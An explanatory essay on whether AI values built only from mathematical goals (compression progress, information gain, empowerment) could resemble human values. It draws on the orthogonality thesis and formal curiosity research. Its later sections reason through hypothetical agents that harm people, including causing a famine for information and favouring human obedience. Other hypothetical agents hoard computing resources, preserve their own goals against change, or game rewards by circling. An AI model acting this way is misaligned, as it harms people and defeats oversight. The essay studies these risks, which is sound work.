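# Whether a machine's values built only from mathematics, logic and statistics could become humanly recognisable

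## What the question asks

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions, so it needs a way to rank results as better or worse. In most systems people supply that ranking, by writing it down or by training the system on human text and ratings. An agent can also run on a goal with no human judgement in it, such as compressing data, gaining information or winning a game. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such an agent would value if it became very capable. Some expect its values to be alien to us, because human values come from a particular evolutionary and cultural history. Others expect the agent to develop concepts such as fairness, harm or beauty if its information processing is complex enough and it faces pressures like those that shaped people.

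Beauty is a good first case because it already has a proposed mathematical account. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an agent that stores everything it observes, keeps looking for ways to encode that record in fewer bits, and earns a reward in proportion to the bits it saves. He proposes that, among comparable patterns, the most beautiful to an observer is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. One of his examples is the pleasure mathematicians take in a simple proof.

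Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, "beautiful" correlated with "elegant" at 0.75 and with "enlightening" at 0.57. Its correlation with "simple" was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. This does not refute Schmidhuber's theory, because a reader's impression of simplicity is not the same as length in a formal language, but it removes the support that his example seemed to give the theory.

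The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota more or less held that "beautiful" is only a mathematician's word for "I understand it". Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested this idea with undergraduates who read Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Students who felt that they understood the proof tended to find it more appealing. Those who did better on a comprehension test or wrote better summaries of the proof did not, as Inglis (2026) reports in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*. The study covered only one proof and one group of students. Still, two fairly natural attempts to replace the human judgement of beauty with something simpler have so far failed, and it is still unclear whether the agent's reward has anything to do with that judgement.

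### Values, goals and utility functions

A value system is whatever in an agent consistently ranks options as better or worse and guides its choices. This definition does not require feelings or language, so it covers both chess programs and people.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a further goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) builds on this distinction to argue for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a machine whose only aim is to play chess as well as possible, and which may dismantle human infrastructure to get material for more circuits. Playing chess is its final goal and building circuits is an instrumental one, but someone who saw only the demolition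 could easily mistake the instrumental goal for the final one.

A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, a chess program might assign 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. If a sharp move leads to a win with probability 0.5, a draw with 0.1 and a loss with 0.4, its expected utility, the sum of each number multiplied by its probability, is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.55. A quiet move with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same outcomes comes to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.60, so the program plays the quiet move. If the value of a draw is lowered to 0.2, the totals become 0.52 and 0.42, and the program plays the sharp move, although its knowledge of chess has not changed.

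John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 when such numbers exist. In Hibbard's statement of the theorem, expected utility reproduces an agent's preferences among gambles if and only if those preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never run in a circle.
- **Continuity:** a gamble that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two.
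- **Independence:** mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side the agent prefers.

These four conditions require only that an agent's preferences be consistent, so an agent that loved cruelty could satisfy all of them.

People's preferences probably do not meet the conditions for being represented by a utility function. One condition is completeness, which requires that, of any two options, a person prefers one or values them equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. That person may find neither option better and yet not think them equal, which breaks completeness. A utility function could then at best approximate a human value system,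 and a machine that ranks everything on one scale would differ from us in the form of its values, whatever it valued.

### Three senses of "built only from mathematics"

A value system is formal in medium when the agent carries it out as calculation. This is true of every AI system, so it cannot settle whether a machine's values could be humanly recognisable. Brains can be described mathematically too. Hibbard cites experiments that found detailed correlations between activity in animal brains and learning algorithms designed by computer scientists, and he concludes that the neurons learn by those same algorithms. The correlations do not establish this, but the argument here does not depend on it. If a mathematical description were enough to make values alien, a good enough neuroscience would make our own values alien to us. Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes the related point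 that neural processes and algorithms can both realise a capacity, but that this does not show whether the two have the same inner life.

So the dispute is about where values come from and what they are about.

A value system is formal in origin when the agent learned or derived it without human examples, text or judgements. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify, because people designed the functions it used to evaluate positions. A program that learns a game by self-play, that is, only by playing against itself, comes much closer, but somebody still chose the game and decided that winning would count as success. Every artificial system starts with some such choice. Formal origin therefore rules out human judgement only as the material from which the agent learns which options are better.

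A value is formal in content when its object is mathematical, such as proofs, compression or information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species whose great passion is building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles must be prime.

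The origin of a machine's values can differ in kind from their content. A program that learned mathematicians' taste in proofs from their ratings would value mathematical objects, but it would have learned to do so from human judgments. A simulated creature that learned to seek food and avoid injury, with no human data in its training, would have values that are formal in origin but concern ordinary bodily needs.

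| System | Formal in medium | Formal in origin | Formal in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (a program that learns to predict human text) | Yes | No: it learns from human writing and usually from human ratings as well | Mostly no: developers train it towards such things as helpfulness and honesty |
| Self-play program | Yes | Yes, once people have fixed the rules and what counts as winning | Yes: a win as the rules define it |
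| Compression-seeking agent | Yes | Yes as to its objective; its observations may still be of human things | Yes: the number of bits saved |

Language models cause the most confusion here. People call them "just statistics", which is a fair description of the medium, but the statistics are those of human writing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words simply by imitating the distribution of that writing. So if a language model sorts actions into fair and unfair much as we do, that is weak evidence that mathematics alone leads to fairness.

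The compression-seeking agent has a milder form of the same problem. Schmidhuber remarks that a system which has to encode many human faces may do so efficiently by forming a prototype face and storing only the deviations from it. Its standard for a good face would then depend on which people it happened to see, even though its objective would contain nothing human.

### Thin and thick concepts

An evaluative concept sorts things as good or bad in some respect. Thin concepts, such as good, right and ought, only evaluate. Thick concepts also describe, and the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* include kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and cruel. Someone told only that an act was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened, but "cruel" implies that somebody probably suffered and that somebody else meant it or did not care.

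Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference", the basic notion of decision theory, is extremely thin, because it ranks one option above another without indicating why. Utility is thin too, since a utility of 0.8 could stand for a rescued child or a well-compressed file. Honesty, beauty, humour and health are thick concepts, which also convey why something is valued. Having preferences therefore does very little to make a machine recognisable, and the main question is whether it would develop anything like the thick concepts.

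Thick concepts may express approval in one context and disapproval in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that many writers think so, with rudeness as an example. A rude remark that would spoil a dinner may be what makes a satire good. A machine that had learned to treat "rude" as always negative would get such cases wrong.

A deeper question is whether the evaluation is part of the concept at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) article surveys this as one of four fundamental questions. Perhaps "cruel" has a descriptive core, and speakers add their disapproval to it. A machine could then learn the core without the disapproval. But if the two are inseparable, a system with no trace of the disapproval would have only a good imitation of the concept, and that imitation might fail on cases far from those it had learned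 from.

### Three grades of recognisability

"Humanly recognisable" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A value system is readable when a human can correctly state what it favours, even if its values don't resemble ours. The pebble sorters are readable to anyone who knows what a prime number is. Schmidhuber's agent is also readable, at least in outline, because he wrote down its reward.

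Concept-sharing requires more. The system must sort cases, including new ones, as a human evaluative concept does. New cases matter because a system could match any finite set of human verdicts by storing them. Perfect agreement is not required, since people disagree with one another. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked a group of mathematicians to assess a single proof and found widespread disagreement about both its aesthetics and its precision. A fair standard would be that a machine disagrees with people no more than they disagree with one another.

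In value-sharing, the strongest grade, the system also favours what falls under the concept for its own sake or, for a concept like cruelty, disfavours it for its own sake.

An invented example shows how much the last two grades can differ. A program writes letters to people who owe money. It estimates how much money each draft will bring in. It also scores the draft's cruelty from 0 to 1, because cruelty helps predict how debtors react. Suppose its cruelty scores agree with those of human judges, even on kinds of letter that are new to it.

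| Draft | Expected payment | Cruelty | Payment − 50 × cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 80 | 0.9 | 35 |
| Stern | 70 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Gentle | 60 | 0.1 | 55 |

The program sends the threatening letter if its utility is the payment alone, and the gentle letter if its utility subtracts 50 times the cruelty score. In both cases it represents cruelty as accurately as we do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model human decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options under separate concepts, weigh the results against one another as far as they can, and then decide. In those terms, both versions of the program complete the evaluation, but they choose different letters because they give the cruelty score different weights.

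Even the second version may fall short of value-sharing. The penalty might represent only the expected cost of lawsuits, in which case the program avoids cruelty instrumentally and a change in the law would remove its restraint. Hibbard describes a corporate AI with this structure. It is instructed to maximise profit, counts the legal consequences of harmful acts as a cost, and commits those acts wherever it can avoid the consequences. Good behaviour in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of which grade a system has reached. One has to look at what it does when the outside reasons for behaving well are gone.

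Much of the disagreement over alien values may come from confusing these grades. Someone who predicts that a superintelligent compressor would be indifferent to suffering is denying value-sharing. If another person replies that any sufficiently good model of the world would contain the concept of suffering, they are defending concept-sharing, and the two could both be right about the same machine.

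### When an ethics would be the machine's own

Having an ethics is arguably different from sharing a human value, since a machine might have moral views that we do not. Lu proposes three conditions under which we could credit an AI with its own ethics, as distinct from principles its designers imposed.

The first is moral reasoning, which for Lu means deriving the principles one ought to follow as well as applying them. Lu holds that present language models fail here because they produce moral sentences by predicting text and cannot work out which principles they should follow. The second is moral intentionality, the intention to do what is right based on principles the system has itself derived. A self-driving car that brakes for pedestrians lacks this because it is following rules that engineers wrote. The third is moral reflection, the capacity to criticise one's own moral framework and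 revise it when it proves inconsistent. Lu argues that a military drone that gets better at sparing medics in simulated training lacks this capacity, because it has learned to collect more reward without revising any framework.

Lu defines all three by what a system can do, and leaves open whether it is conscious, has rights or bears responsibility, and whether moral claims are ever true. The test does not require a system to agree with human ethics either. Lu thinks a shared capacity for reflection might lead humans and machines to agree on some judgements, but that a superintelligent system's ethics might also become incomprehensible to us.

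The conditions help show how much a system can lack while still behaving well, but they are harder to apply than they look. Lu's verdict on language models rests on a claim about what they cannot do, and Lu reports no experiment that tests it. Lu also argues that observers credited the chess program Deep Blue with brute calculation but came to credit AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, with insight, because it found new strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. A machine with novel and instructive moral responses might, on this view, earn the same credit. But the result of a Go game showed whether AlphaGo's strange moves were any good, and no comparable result exists for a strange moral judgement. And if a system's principles became incomprehensible to us, it is hard to see what would justify calling them moral principles, unless at least some of its concepts still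 sorted cases roughly as ours do.

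## Goals that can be written entirely in mathematics

Researchers have written down several goals whose formulas mention no person, feeling or moral rule. Winning a game is one, and computing the digits of pi is about the simplest. Researchers designed compression progress, information gain and empowerment as general motives that an agent could have in almost any environment. Each of these three resembles something people value, and its formula is exact enough for readers to see where the two differ.

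### Compression progress and curiosity

Schmidhuber ties interest to the rate at which beauty, in his sense of a short encoding, is increasing for an observer. His formula is

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is a piece of data, O(t) is the state of the observer at time t, and B and I are the beauty and interestingness of D to that observer. The symbol ∂/∂t means the rate of change over time, and ∼ means "is proportional to". In practice an agent learns in steps, and its reward for a step is L₁ − L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the encoded lengths, in bits, of the same record before and after the step.

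Suppose the agent meets three strings of 1,000 bits each, and already knows a short way to describe repetition.

| String | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same symbol throughout | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the agent can learn | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The agent gets no reward for the constant string or the noise, which is how the theory accounts for boredom. Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that sits in the dark and one that faces a screen of white noise. The learnable string gives a reward of 600 bits once and nothing after that. Schmidhuber explains musical taste the same way. Listeners avoid a song they have heard ten times in a row, and songs whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar.

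This looks a good deal like curiosity but less like a love of beauty, because the formula rewards only changes in beauty. An agent that had fully learned a sonata would have no reason to play it again, whereas people return for years to music they know by heart. Schmidhuber also leaves out pleasures that have other sources, such as the pleasure of a song that recalls a first kiss. That is a reasonable limit for a theory, but it excludes much of what people mean when they call a song beautiful.

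A practical difficulty is that the agent learns its reward only after it has done the work. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They define Kʳ(x) as the length of the shortest program that produces the string x within r steps of computation. As r grows, this length stays level for long stretches, then drops when r is large enough for a shorter program to produce x. They prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in three simple systems, each capable of any computation.

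An agent that followed this rule would abandon stalled problems, which is often sensible. But mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350 years, with long periods of little progress, and many people would consider such persistence one of the better kinds of curiosity.

### Information gain and the love of truth

In 2011 Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described an agent that needs no teacher and no outside reward, because its only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent starts with a collection of hypotheses about what its world is like. Each hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) assigns probabilities to observations, and the agent gives it a weight w(ν), which is the probability that ν is true. The agent's overall forecast of an observation x is the weighted average

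ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

where Σ means a sum over all the hypotheses.

There are two obvious ways to turn this into a goal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the thesis of the computer scientist Jan Leike, calls the two resulting agents entropy-seeking and information-seeking. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of −log₂ ξ(x), which is large when the agent thought x unlikely, so it seeks surprise. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected value of

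G = Σ w(ν | x) · log₂ [ w(ν | x) / w(ν) ]

where w(ν | x) is the weight of hypothesis ν after the agent has seen x. G measures in bits how far the observation has moved the agent's beliefs.

Suppose the agent thinks a closed door is equally likely to lead to a garden or a brick wall. Opening the door shows which it is, so G is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit. If the agent instead tosses a coin it knows is fair, each toss has a surprise of 1 bit, but G is 0 because no hypothesis becomes more or less likely. The entropy-seeking agent would keep tossing the coin forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and it learns to predict correctly even the consequences of actions it does not take.

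This is closer to a love of truth than compression progress is to a love of beauty. The agent gains nothing from a comforting belief, since only evidence changes the weights. But the formula counts bits regardless of what they are about. Learning the exact positions of the stones in a gravel drive could yield far more bits than learning the cause of a disease. Some people collect facts this way, though most think certain truths matter more than others. Love of truth also usually includes honesty towards other people, but G gives the agent no reason to tell anyone what it has found.

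### Empowerment and freedom

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the one-step version, which in slightly simplified notation is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action, and S′ is what its sensors register next. I is the mutual information between A and S′, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

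Suppose an agent is on a grid square from which the moves north, south, east and west lead to four different squares. If it chooses each move with probability 1/4, an onlooker is uncertain among four equally likely results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the move removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other choice of probabilities gives more, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so only three results are possible and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On ice so slippery that every move ends on a random square, empowerment is zero.

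Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that always walks north still has 2 bits of it on the open square, much as a person who never travels may still value a passport. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), in which simulated agents reshape their surroundings to gain empowerment, cites studies of people performing control tasks. The participants associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. So the formula probably captures part of what people want when they want to be free.

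Empowerment does not measure whether the options are any good. A prisoner choosing among four cells and a graduate choosing among four careers both have 2 bits. The number also depends on which differences the sensors register. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the calculation includes a matrix that selects the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. Somebody has to choose that matrix, and the choice can bring in a human view of what matters.

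### Digits of pi

A fixed task, such as writing out the digits of π, needs even less mathematics. The agent writes down digits d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and its utility is the largest n for which the first n digits are all correct. The correct digits follow from a formula such as π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

Schmidhuber points out that the digits of pi look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates all of them. An agent rewarded for compression progress would gain a great deal when it found that program and nothing from any digit it computed afterwards, whereas an agent rewarded for computing digits earns as much for the billionth as for the first.

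People have spent years extending the known digits of pi, so the agent's goal isn't wholly foreign. But they usually do it for the challenge, for recognition or to test a computer, and they can get tired of it. Like the pebble sorters' goal, the agent's is easy to understand but has little in common with ours.

### What curious agents did

The best-known test of such motives, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), used a cruder formula. Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 standard test environments, many of them Atari games, without giving them the score. An agent's only reward was its prediction error, the gap between what it predicted it would observe next and what it observed. In many of the games, this was enough to produce fairly good play. Two of these agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up long rallies, which neither would have done if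 it had been rewarded for winning points.

The study suggests one reason for this success is that game designers tend to put new scenery and events where a good player will find them, so seeking novelty often means doing what the designer hoped the player would do. This weakens the result as evidence about purely mathematical goals, because the same motive might produce nothing recognisable in an environment that nobody had designed.

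An agent rewarded for prediction error can also collect reward from noise without learning anything, because noise is always unpredictable. Schmidhuber had identified this weakness by 1991. Burda's team tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes attempted remedies, including rewarding a fall in prediction error, ignoring whatever the agent's actions do not affect, and counting visits to each state. The second remedy fails when the agent can change the channel, because its actions then affect the noise. Counting visits works in small worlds but becomes impractical when there are too many states.

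Rewarding improvement, as Schmidhuber recommends, solves the television problem, but Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) note in *OMNI* that an agent can still go on learning trivial things indefinitely, for example by rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. They argue that every formula for what is interesting will have a similar loophole, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They instead asked a language model to judge, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about what is interesting and what is dull.

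They tried this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. One group of agents practised tasks at random. A second practised the tasks on which their success rate was changing fastest. A third did the same, but the language model GPT-3 picked out the boring tasks and the program cut the chance of practising them by a factor of 1,000.

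| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 |

The language model helped. The researchers had decided which tasks were boring, so the experiment shows that the model could recover a distinction that people make and that learning progress alone misses. The model also worked when the researchers made the boring tasks in other ways, by combining two interesting tasks or by renaming one. But the experiment doesn't rule out a formula that could do the same. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to judge newly invented tasks against the most similar ones in an archive. In both systems, the standard for what counts as interesting is mathematical only in how it is represented, because it comes from human writing.

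Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what helps a person learn need not help a machine, which has a different architecture and knows different things. They allow that all general intelligences may eventually converge on a shared sense of what is interesting, but they do not think current language models have it yet. The objection is fair if the aim is to build a machine that improves itself. It also implies that a machine following its own compression progress might, at least for a long time, be interested in things we find dull.

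### Which mathematics is interesting

A formula is most likely to match a human standard in mathematics, if it can anywhere, because theorems and proofs are themselves formal objects. Researchers have been attempting this since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM generated concepts in elementary set theory and number theory, guided by 243 hand-written rules about what was worth pursuing. Each rule recorded a human opinion, so the program's standards came largely from Lenat.

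*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for rules to score how interesting a mathematical concept is. The search uses FERMAT, an environment that starts from a few definitions and builds new concepts and conjectures from them. A language model proposes scoring rules as short programs, and an evolutionary process keeps the ones that lead to the most discoveries. A discovery is any of 180 items taken from an introductory number theory textbook.

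Starting from basic arithmetic, the system found an average of 4.4 of the 180 items in a one-minute run when it made random choices. It found 8.6 with the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, and 24.0 with the evolved measures, though the four evolutionary runs differed widely. The system reached powers and prime numbers, but it overrated the concept of equality and filled its theories with redundant or empty statements.

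The evolved measures are ordinary computer programs, and nothing in them refers to people, but the textbook determined which of them survived. Because this selection was not purely formal, even though the programs are, the rediscovery of prime numbers is not a case of mathematics leading a machine to human taste on its own.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, propose a standard that depends less on human choices. They argue that the mathematics people value is the small part of all valid deduction that compresses well by naming pieces of reasoning and reusing the names. They tested this on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Its entries stay about equally long, however many layers of definitions lie beneath them. But if every name is replaced with what it stands for, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry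 would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

These measurements show that existing mathematics compresses extremely well, but not that everything compressible is interesting. One of the two measures that Aksenov and colleagues suggest gives a high score to a short statement with an enormous proof. But they also observe that random logical formulas yield short statements whose proofs are, as far as anyone knows, exponentially long, and they place these outside the mathematics that people care about. On its own, the measure would therefore favour some very dull theorems. This is presumably one reason they combine it with a second measure, of how much definitions shorten a statement, and with the theorem's role in supporting other valuable results.

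*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) checked such measures against what mathematicians do. One test used the theorems that Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file. A measure scores 0.5 if it ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field no more often than chance, and 1 if it always does.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to length of statement | 0.685 |
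| Number of layers of earlier results beneath the theorem | 0.725 |
| A language model shown only the statement | 0.759 |
| All the formal features together | 0.783 |
| All the features and the language model | 0.813 |

The combination did surprisingly well, and better than any single formula, without any information about how later mathematicians used a theorem. One set of weights preserved between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for three ways of singling out theorems in Mathlib. Fitting separate weights for each field of mathematics gave no improvement, so algebraists and probabilists apparently do not differ in taste, at least as far as these features can capture it. The same weights partly carried over to two other libraries with different logical foundations.

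This is the best evidence so far that a human standard of interest has a large formal component. It falls short of a formal definition in two ways. First, Gangloff had to fit the weights to human choices. Second, the formal features were weak at distinguishing real theorems from dull variants written by a language model. After Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, they identified the real theorem in its group in only 33% of cases, against 21% for chance, and even that small advantage did not extend to kinds of variant missing from the training data. The features can roughly locate interesting theorems, but they do little to explain why mathematicians chose those exact statements over slightly weaker or more special ones.

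Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of school competition problems with those of 63 people recruited online. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages, about as much as one half of the participants' ratings accounted for in the other half's. But for a typical participant, difficulty accounted for less than half of the variation in interest, while for models trained to reason at length it accounted for 90% or more. These models seem to have learned something close to "hard problems are interesting", which is the kind of simple proxy that OMNI was supposed to avoid.

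### The same goals pursued without limit

Nobody has built an agent capable enough to show where these goals ultimately lead, so the conclusions below are deductions from the formulas. A weak agent in a small world may never face a situation in which its goal and the human value require different actions.

An agent rewarded for compression progress could get its reward from a device that prints a million bits calculated from a secret key and reveals the key an hour later. The bits look like noise until the agent has the key, which lets it compress them to a few hundred. The agent earns almost a million bits of reward, and the device can start again with a new key. A person would lose interest after the second printout, but the agent would prefer the device to physics or painting if the device saved more bits per hour. If the agent had no such device, it would have good reason to build one.

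The information-seeking agent would gain little from the device, unless it could learn something about its world from the keys themselves. The total it can expect to learn never exceeds its initial uncertainty. If that was finite, the agent may eventually have almost nothing left to learn, and will then be indifferent to everything else that happens. Until then, it would value an experiment only for the information it gained. Causing a famine, for example, might teach it a lot about how people behave in one. The proof that the agent avoids traps does not rule out such harm, because it covers only situations the agent itself could not escape.

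An agent that maximises empowerment accumulates options but never uses them for anything. People often value freedom because it lets them commit themselves, say by marrying or by giving ten years to one piece of work, and such commitments usually close off alternatives. Although the formula resembles a love of freedom, taken to the extreme it leads to a kind of tyranny. Other people's independent choices make the results of the agent's actions less certain and so lower its empowerment, while their reliable obedience raises it.

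So it matters whose empowerment the formula measures. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the formula to a person who shares an environment with a robot, and calculates how much the person's actions can influence the future given how the robot behaves. A robot that tried to keep this number high would have some reason to stay out of the person's way. The mathematics is nearly the same as before, but the designer decides that human options are the ones that count.

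The digit-computing agent's goal is to compute more digits. Because the goal has no stopping point, such as the first million digits, the agent always has a reason to use more memory and computing time, whatever else they might have been used for.

People who value discovery, truth or freedom rarely reach these extremes, partly because they also value other things. A curious person might stop an experiment because they are hungry or because it is hurting somebody. Each of the four formulas has a single term, so nothing in it can outweigh the quantity it counts. A designer could add more terms, but would probably consult human values to decide what those terms should measure and how much weight to give them.

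## The case that such values would be alien to us

It may seem that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single mathematical goal would notice how narrow the goal was and begin to care about other things as well. The argument that it would not, and that its values would remain alien to us, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals.
2. Human values come from a particular evolutionary and cultural history.
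3. Human values are complex, and leaving out one part can ruin the whole.
4. A process with no human input is therefore very unlikely to arrive at them.

Most people who make this argument worry that a powerful AI would be dangerous. But a dangerous agent need not have strange values, and some of the argument's premises are better support for danger than for strange values.

### Intelligence and final goals

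In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It can show people how to get what they want, but their wants must come from somewhere else. He therefore wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Bostrom uses Hume's view to answer people who think a very intelligent agent would have to want whatever it learned was good. If beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, the agent could learn everything about goodness and still not want it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, describes the orthogonality thesis as related to Hume's claim but narrower, because "intelligence" and "final goal" are thinner notions than "reason" and "morality".

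The thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. Bostrom suggests that an agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do, or might become extremely intelligent without forming any beliefs that motivate it. He also defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

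This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Someone who doubts that a truly intelligent being would devote itself to paperclips may be using "intelligent" to mean something closer to wisdom, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. The thesis also leaves open whether there are moral truths that a perfect reasoner would feel bound to follow.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more direct argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person works out how to make a great many cubes, and keeps going even though cubes are boring. The same calculations could directly drive the actions of another agent that has no family to feed and receives no payment. It would make cubes for their own sake, and be just as good at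 it. It might also be better than any human at working out which action is morally best, without the answer affecting what it does.

The argument holds only if the seller's knowledge of cube-making would still work without the rest of the seller's mind. A person may know which problems matter and which to ignore partly because of everything else they care about. If so, nobody could simply attach the knowledge to a different goal.

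People sometimes change their final goals after reflecting on them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument against expecting the same of a superintelligent agent. An agent that only maximises a utility function will never choose an action that it predicts would alter that function. Suppose the cube-maker expects to produce a million cubes if it keeps its goal and none if it takes up painting. It compares the two futures by counting cubes, so it keeps its goal.

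In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung adds that people's final goals may also be independent of intelligence, if those goals are basic drives such as those for food and oxygen. He says nobody revises the goal of eating or breathing. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. His better reply is that final goals may be independent of intelligence in machines even if they are not in people, because machines and people come about so differently.

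Bostrom allows some exceptions to the rule that an agent protects its goals. It might make keeping promises a final goal so that others would be willing to deal with it. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. In both cases, the agent's existing goals determine which change is worth making. These changes would bring the agent closer to human values only if it had something to gain from humans.

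### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. Christian Tarsney states it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any goal we like. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any method of training will make some goals easier to instil than others.

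A machine's goals could be almost anything, but it does not follow that they will probably be strange. Knowing which goals are possible does not tell us how likely each one is, just as knowing that a die can land on any of six faces does not tell us whether it is loaded.

For some evidence of how likely such values are, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Researchers can train a system to become very good at collecting almost any reward that is not too rare. Some video game agents have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points, so they became more skilled without their goal becoming any more sensible. However, Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

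Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers the more general principle that we should expect an AI to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to preserve those motivations. A system's likely goals then depend on how it came about, so the case for alien values has to show that a process without human input would tend not to produce human values. The premises about history and complexity are meant to show this.

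### The history behind human values

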